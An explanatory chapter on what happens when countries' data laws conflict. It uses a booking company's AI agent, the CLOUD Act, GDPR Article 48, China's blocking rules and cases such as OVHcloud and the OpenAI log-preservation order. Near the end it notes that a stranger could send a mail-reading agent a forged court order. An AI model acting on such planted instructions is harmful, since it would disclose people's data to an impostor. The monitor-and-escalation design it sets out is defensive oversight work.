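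## What can an agent do when two countries' laws conflict?

A foreign court can demand data even if it is kept in Europe. If a US judge orders the booking company to hand over its agent's logs, American law may require a disclosure that European or Chinese law forbids. Most differences between data laws are milder, because one law requires more than another.

### Stricter laws and contradictory laws

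Suppose a traveller asks the company for a copy of her data. The company normally has one month to answer under the GDPR and 45 days under California's privacy act, so an answer within a month satisfies both. The strictest law can differ from one question to the next. For example, the company can follow both the GDPR's limits on reusing her data and the Chinese rules on notifying her before exporting it.

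Now suppose she validly asks the company to delete a record, and a US court orders it to keep that record. The company can't satisfy both laws by following the stricter one.

Sets make the difference exact. For each applicable law i, let Pᵢ be the actions it prohibits and Dᵢ the actions it requires:

`a is safe ⇔ a ∉ P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ`

`true conflict ⇔ Dᵢ ∩ Pⱼ ≠ ∅ for some i ≠ j`

An action is safe if no applicable law prohibits it. Two laws truly conflict when one requires an action that the other prohibits, so a company breaks one of them whether or not it acts.

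Whether two laws conflict depends largely on how narrowly someone describes the action. A law may prohibit a company from handing over a whole log today but allow it to hand over ten entries with bystanders' names blacked out, or the whole log next month with official approval. If the court accepts one of these alternatives, the company can obey both laws. Lawyers resolve many conflicts this way.

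### A US order for the booking logs

Suppose US prosecutors suspect that someone paid a bribe at the meeting in Singapore. They obtain court orders for everything the booking agent recorded about the Madrid and Shanghai employees. The records are in three places:

| Records | Holder | What stands in the way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of prompts in Virginia | Model provider | Mainly its contract with the company | Usually no true conflict |
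| Agent's log in Frankfurt | German company | The GDPR, unless the company has a legal basis and a ground for the transfer | A conflict if the order demands more than the GDPR allows |
| Staff file and mailbox in Shanghai | Shanghai subsidiary | Chinese law, until the authorities approve | A true conflict if the court won't wait |

The Shanghai employee's passport number appears in all three copies, so the law that protects it depends on which copy the prosecutors ask for. They can get the copy in Virginia most easily. The agent also emailed all three bookings to Shanghai, so the Chinese rule now covers a copy of the Madrid employee's booking.

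### Article 48 of the GDPR

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's judgment or a foreign authority's decision requiring the disclosure of personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks another to obtain evidence for it. The article doesn't forbid every disclosure made without such an agreement, because it leaves the GDPR's other grounds for transfer intact.

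Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), a company that receives a foreign order for personal data needs both a legal basis for disclosing the data and a ground for transferring it. The order itself doesn't provide either one. The guidelines cover requests from tax offices and banking regulators as well as courts, whatever the authority calls its request. If a treaty provides only for cooperation between governments, the company should generally refer the foreign authority to the treaty process.

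The EDPB rules out performance of a contract as a legal basis, considers consent usually inappropriate, and accepts the company's legitimate interests only in exceptional circumstances. A processor that receives an order must tell the controller and follow its instructions, unless EU or national law forbids it to tell the controller for important reasons of public interest.

For the transfer itself, the German company might use the exception for legal claims in Article 49. The EDPB's 2018 guidelines accept that this can cover a company defending itself in a foreign corruption investigation. The company could then send the entries about the Singapore trip, after removing irrelevant details such as the diabetes note. Sending a year of everyone's bookings would be harder to justify.

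The Article 48 guidelines leave out a common case, in which a foreign authority orders a parent company in its own country to produce data, and the parent asks its EU subsidiary for it. The EDPB considers this outside Article 48, but the subsidiary still has to justify the transfer. An agent makes that requirement easy to miss. If an American parent's agent can query a Spanish subsidiary's database, someone in the legal department in Chicago can ask it to collect the documents, and the data leaves Spain before anyone at the subsidiary has considered the GDPR.

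### The CLOUD Act

The US Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act in March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering whether a warrant could compel Microsoft to hand over emails it stored in Dublin. The act requires providers of communications or remote computing services to preserve or disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Investigators still need the same warrant or order as before.

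The model provider in Virginia probably counts as such a provider, so US authorities could still demand the prompts if it moved its server to Ireland. An ordinary employer usually doesn't count, but when US courts order any company to produce documents, they apply a similar test of whether the company controls them.

A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow a CLOUD Act order if the customer is neither an American nor a US resident and disclosure risks breaking the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the act. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements, and the EU has been negotiating one since 2019. For other countries, the provider must rely on comity, the respect that courts give to foreign laws and interests.

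The act is less unusual than its critics suggest. The law firm Osler points out that Canada and the United Kingdom have similar powers, and that under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation a court in one member state can order a provider in another to produce data stored anywhere. The regulation has applied since August 2026.

### China's approval rule

Article 41 of China's PIPL forbids handlers from giving personal information stored in mainland China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without the approval of the Chinese authorities. Article 36 of the Data Security Law extends the ban to all kinds of data and applies to organisations and individuals in China. If the consequences are serious, a company that violates Article 36 can be fined up to 5 million yuan and can lose its business licence.

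These are blocking statutes, laws that forbid handing data to a foreign court or authority without approval at home. Unlike China's export rules, they contain no exemption for small amounts or routine records. The booking company can legally send the Shanghai file to Frankfurt to book a hotel, but it needs approval before the Shanghai office gives the same file to an American court.

Whether either article applies depends on where the data is stored, and by their wording, neither covers the copy the agent already made in Frankfurt. The company shouldn't use this to justify fetching a new copy for the prosecutors, since the original export was for a hotel booking and a Chinese regulator would probably treat the new copy as evasion.

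### How US courts weigh blocking statutes

France has had a blocking statute since 1968, and US courts developed their approach largely in response to it. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale*, a 1987 case about the crash of a French-made plane, the Supreme Court held that the statute did not deprive an American court of the power to order a party to produce evidence. The court also declined to require litigants to use the treaty on foreign evidence first. Instead, judges should consider:

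- how important the documents are to the case;
- how specific the request is;
- whether the information originated in the United States;
- whether there is another way to get it;
- how far refusal would harm important American interests, or disclosure those of the other country.

Lower courts often also consider the hardship to the company and whether it acted in good faith. They give more weight to a real threat of prosecution at home than to a statute that nobody enforces.

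Chinese law has not automatically protected companies from US demands for records. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld contempt fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had not handed over records about a Hong Kong company suspected of helping North Korea avoid sanctions. The banks argued that Chinese law required the US government to request the records through its treaty with China, but the courts accepted that a treaty request would probably be futile. The case predates China's 2021 data laws, which give companies a clearer prohibition to cite, but US courts still apply the same balancing test.

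For the booking company, the fourth factor may matter most. The log in Frankfurt contains the same hotel booking as the mailbox in Shanghai, so a judge could order production of the log alone. That would avoid the conflict with Chinese law, but only because the agent had already copied the data out of China.

### The Canadian order to OVHcloud

In April 2024 an Ontario court ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud and its Canadian subsidiary to give police the subscriber and account data linked to four internet addresses, but not the content of communications. The servers were in France, the United Kingdom and Australia. The order came from a national security investigation, according to *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), an article by a Canadian lawyer who helps companies respond to police requests.

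OVHcloud preserved the data but argued that French law prevented it from disclosing the data directly. heise online's *Canadian Court*, which is based on court documents, reports that the French economy ministry confirmed this in two letters. The French justice ministry promised to speed up a request through official channels.

In *Décision d'un tribunal canadien concernant OVHcloud*, Lachaud, a member of the French parliament, later asked the government how it would protect the company. The government replied in March 2026 that the blocking statute forbids giving foreign authorities information that affects France's security, sovereignty or essential economic interests, and requires foreign evidence-gathering to go through treaties. An individual who breaks the law risks six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, and a company risks a fine of €90,000.

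Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order on 25 September 2025. She held that the French parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada because the group had data centres there and presented itself online as one global business. In an earlier investigation, the Canadian subsidiary had supplied data about an address hosted in Germany, which she counted as evidence that it had possession or control. She accepted that the blocking statute applied but saw no real risk of prosecution, since France had rarely enforced the statute. She considered the treaty route optional and found that national security outweighed comity.

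*What digital sovereignty?* disputes most of this reasoning. The precedent on virtual presence concerned the website Craigslist, which had told police it would comply with a Canadian order, whereas OVHcloud rejected the court's jurisdiction. The article argues that a subsidiary doesn't control its parent just because it passes on a request, and it warns that Canada could hardly object if a foreign court ordered a Toronto company to break Canadian law.

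There is a good argument for some power over data abroad, because otherwise a suspect could put records out of reach by renting a foreign server. But that argument is weaker here, since the data was already safe and France had offered a quick way to get it. The judge's point about enforcement also creates an odd incentive, because a country that wants foreign courts to respect its blocking statute has to prosecute its own companies for obeying those courts.

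OVHcloud applied for judicial review in October 2025. OVHcloud (2026) confirmed on 31 July that Canadian authorities had since brought criminal charges against both companies for failing to comply with the order and for obstruction of justice. The company plans to contest the charges and still urges Canada to use the treaty, under which France expects to process a request within weeks.

The ruling matters for companies with agents because an agent's access to data could be used as evidence of control. If one instance of help with a German address counts against a subsidiary, an agent that can open databases in Madrid, Shanghai and Los Angeles at any time would be much stronger evidence.

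### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

The conflict in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI was about deleting data. The newspaper wanted chat logs as evidence of how ChatGPT used its articles, but OpenAI normally deletes a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it.

Wang's *Order* (2025) says that the magistrate judge refused in January to require "wholesale preservation" of the logs, and that she had also asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats of users who had requested deletion. On 13 May 2025 she ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users or privacy laws required it to delete. Days later, the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

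OpenAI filed a formal objection on 3 June (OpenAI, 2025), and District Judge Sidney Stein rejected it later that month. OpenAI told users that it was complying "because we must follow the law" while it challenged the demand. The order also covered businesses that used OpenAI's models through its API, unless OpenAI had agreed to store none of their data. A European company whose agent ran on one of these models could therefore have promised to delete an employee's data when OpenAI was not free to delete it.

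It was not entirely clear whether the American order conflicted with EU law. The right to erasure has an exception for data that is necessary for legal claims, which could cover chats that reproduced the newspaper's articles. It is hard to see how it could cover every deleted chat in Europe about someone's illness or divorce. The separate exception for legal duties applies only to duties under EU law or a member state's law, so an American order doesn't qualify.

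The parties ended the dispute by agreement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), approved in October, ended the duty to save new logs as of 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. OpenAI must keep the logs it had already saved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must still save new logs from accounts linked to a list of web domains, including Spanish and British ones, wherever the requests come from.

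So European users regained most of their deletion rights, but no court decided whether the American order or the GDPR took priority. The exception does show that a preservation order can vary by location, if the company has recorded where each request came from.

### What policy engines do with a clash

A policy engine needs a setting for cases where one rule permits an action and another forbids it. XACML, the older access control standard, calls these settings combining algorithms. Under "deny-overrides", the engine blocks the action if any rule forbids it, while "permit-overrides" allows the action if any rule permits it. "First-applicable" uses the first rule that fits, so the result depends on the order of the rules.

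ODRL, a language for writing data-sharing terms, has a property called "conflict" with three possible values. Under "perm", permissions override prohibitions, and under "prohibit", prohibitions override permissions. Under "invalid", the default, any conflict voids the whole policy. A program then has no policy for that data, and what it does next depends on its developer.

Companies tend to choose the setting in which refusal wins, because a blocked call looks harmless. This works if the laws differ only in strictness, since combining every law's prohibitions is exactly the test for a safe action. But it fails in a true conflict:

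| Setting | Delete the refrigerator note (EU law requires it, a US order forbids it) | Give the Shanghai file to a US court (the court requires it, Chinese law forbids it) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal wins | The note stays, in breach of EU law | The file stays, in breach of the US order |
| Permission wins | The note goes, in breach of the US order | The file goes, in breach of Chinese law |

The engines have no built-in way to detect this. ODRL's conflict setting ranks permissions against prohibitions but does not cover duties. XACML lets a rule attach an obligation, such as "keep a copy", to its decision, but the engine passes on only the obligations that match the final decision. If one law's rule is "permit, and keep a copy" and another's is "deny", the engine returns "deny" without the duty to keep a copy.

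A policy enforcement point also acts only when the agent proposes something. If a court's deadline passes and the agent has done nothing, there is no tool call to check. A company can deal with both problems by keeping a separate list of duties, each with its legal source and deadline:

1. The monitor compares each proposed action with the prohibitions of every applicable law.
2. If a law prohibits the action and no law requires it, the monitor blocks the call.
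3. If the action is also on the list of duties, the monitor holds the call and reports a conflict to a person.
4. A scheduled check looks for duties that are close to their deadline, whether or not the agent has proposed anything.

While a person decides, the company can often take an interim step that does less damage. If a deletion is disputed, it could move the record to a store the agent can't read. The employee's note would still exist, but the agent would no longer use it to book her rooms. This resembles the "preserve and segregate" order in the OpenAI case, but it doesn't make the delay lawful under the GDPR.

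### Separate systems for each region

The booking company could give each office its own agent, memory and logs, with no access to any other office's. This would prevent conflicts that arise only because an agent copied data into another country. If the Shanghai employee's file is never copied to Virginia, the American provider has nothing about that employee to disclose.

Separation doesn't help if the law gives the parent company control over its subsidiary's records. In *Banque Toronto Dominion*, a 2025 case that *What digital sovereignty?* discusses, a Quebec court found that a bank had enough control over a foreign subsidiary to produce the subsidiary's records. An American judge could reason similarly about the German company and its Shanghai subsidiary. Separation also doesn't help when a single record falls under two laws from the start, such as the file of the Los Angeles employee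 who spends three months in Shanghai.

### Keys held by the customer

If the company encrypts its stored logs and keeps the keys, the cloud provider can hand over only unreadable data. The CLOUD Act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt what they store. An investigator who wants readable text therefore has to go to the company, which largely removes the conflict for the provider.

The company then faces the conflict itself. It may prefer this, since it can use the treaty route or object in court, whereas a provider might comply without telling it. Customer-held keys do not protect prompts while a hosted model is processing them, because the model needs plain text. They also don't settle a dispute about retention, because destroying the key to a record in effect destroys the record.

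### Referral to a lawyer

An agent should not decide which country's law to break. It should refer the conflict to a person. This is more practical than referring everyday data questions, because true conflicts are rare and have recognisable triggers, such as a court order, a letter from a foreign authority, or a request to delete a record that is under a preservation order. An agent that reads mail also needs this rule for security, since a stranger could send it a forged court order.

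A lawyer can look for an action that both laws allow, though referring the conflict to her does not by itself resolve it. In France, she can ask the economy ministry's information service for a formal opinion on whether the blocking statute applies, and send that opinion to the foreign authority. In China, she can apply for approval. She can also ask the court for more time or a narrower order.

Redaction is often the most useful of these alternatives. In a Canadian lawsuit, the carmaker BMW had to produce documents containing personal data protected by the GDPR. Fasken, the firm that represented BMW, reports in *International Comity Prevails* (2024) that an Ontario appeal court let the company black out irrelevant personal data. Redaction removes a conflict if the court needs the document but not the identities of the people in it. It would not have helped OVHcloud, because the police wanted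 the subscribers' identities.

### Agreements between governments

Governments can remove a true conflict by agreeing to change the laws that cause it. Under a CLOUD Act agreement, each country lifts the legal barriers that would stop its providers from answering the other's covered orders. For the EU, the EDPB accepts that an agreement can provide both the legal basis for disclosing data and the ground for transferring it. But agreements cover only certain authorities and crimes, and they usually don't cover private lawsuits like the one against OpenAI.

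Canada is working on agreements of both kinds. A bill before its parliament, the *Loi concernant l'accès légal*, provides for enforcing certain foreign decisions that demand subscriber information held in Canada. Geist (2026), in *What If the U.S. Demanded This?*, examines a digital deal between Canada and the EU by imagining that the United States had set the same conditions. Under the conditions Geist describes, Canadian police and security agencies would not have powers over cloud providers that conflict with the other side's rules on government access to data. The other side could also suspend or revoke the deal if Canada no longer met its standards. A binding condition of this kind in a deal with the EU might prevent another case like OVHcloud's.

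The United States and China have a treaty for sharing evidence in criminal cases, but the 2019 bank case shows that American courts expect little from it. The company therefore has to hope that, for the Shanghai file, the Chinese authorities approve the request or the American court excuses the delay.

### Compatible contract clauses

A less serious problem arises when each region has its own model contract for data transfers. Suppose the hotel service in Singapore receives guests' names under the EU's standard clauses and passes them to a support company in Colombia. The support company may already use the model clauses of the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, a group of authorities from Latin America, Spain and Portugal. Until recently, it was unclear whether those clauses were good enough for data from the EU.

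The EDPB's *Statement 3/2026 on use of other model clauses* (2026) welcomes the European Commission's position that companies can use certain other model clauses to pass on data received under the EU's standard clauses. They may use either the Ibero-American clauses or those of the Council of Europe, subject to conditions set by the Commission, according to the EDPB's announcement of 13 November. The position covers only these later transfers, so the German company still needs its own ground for sending the names to Singapore.

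This removes a difference in paperwork between laws that a company could already obey together. It also simplifies an agent's register, because more contracts count as a valid basis for the next transfer. It does not affect court orders, although a contract can require the support company to report a demand from the Colombian police and to challenge it if there are grounds.
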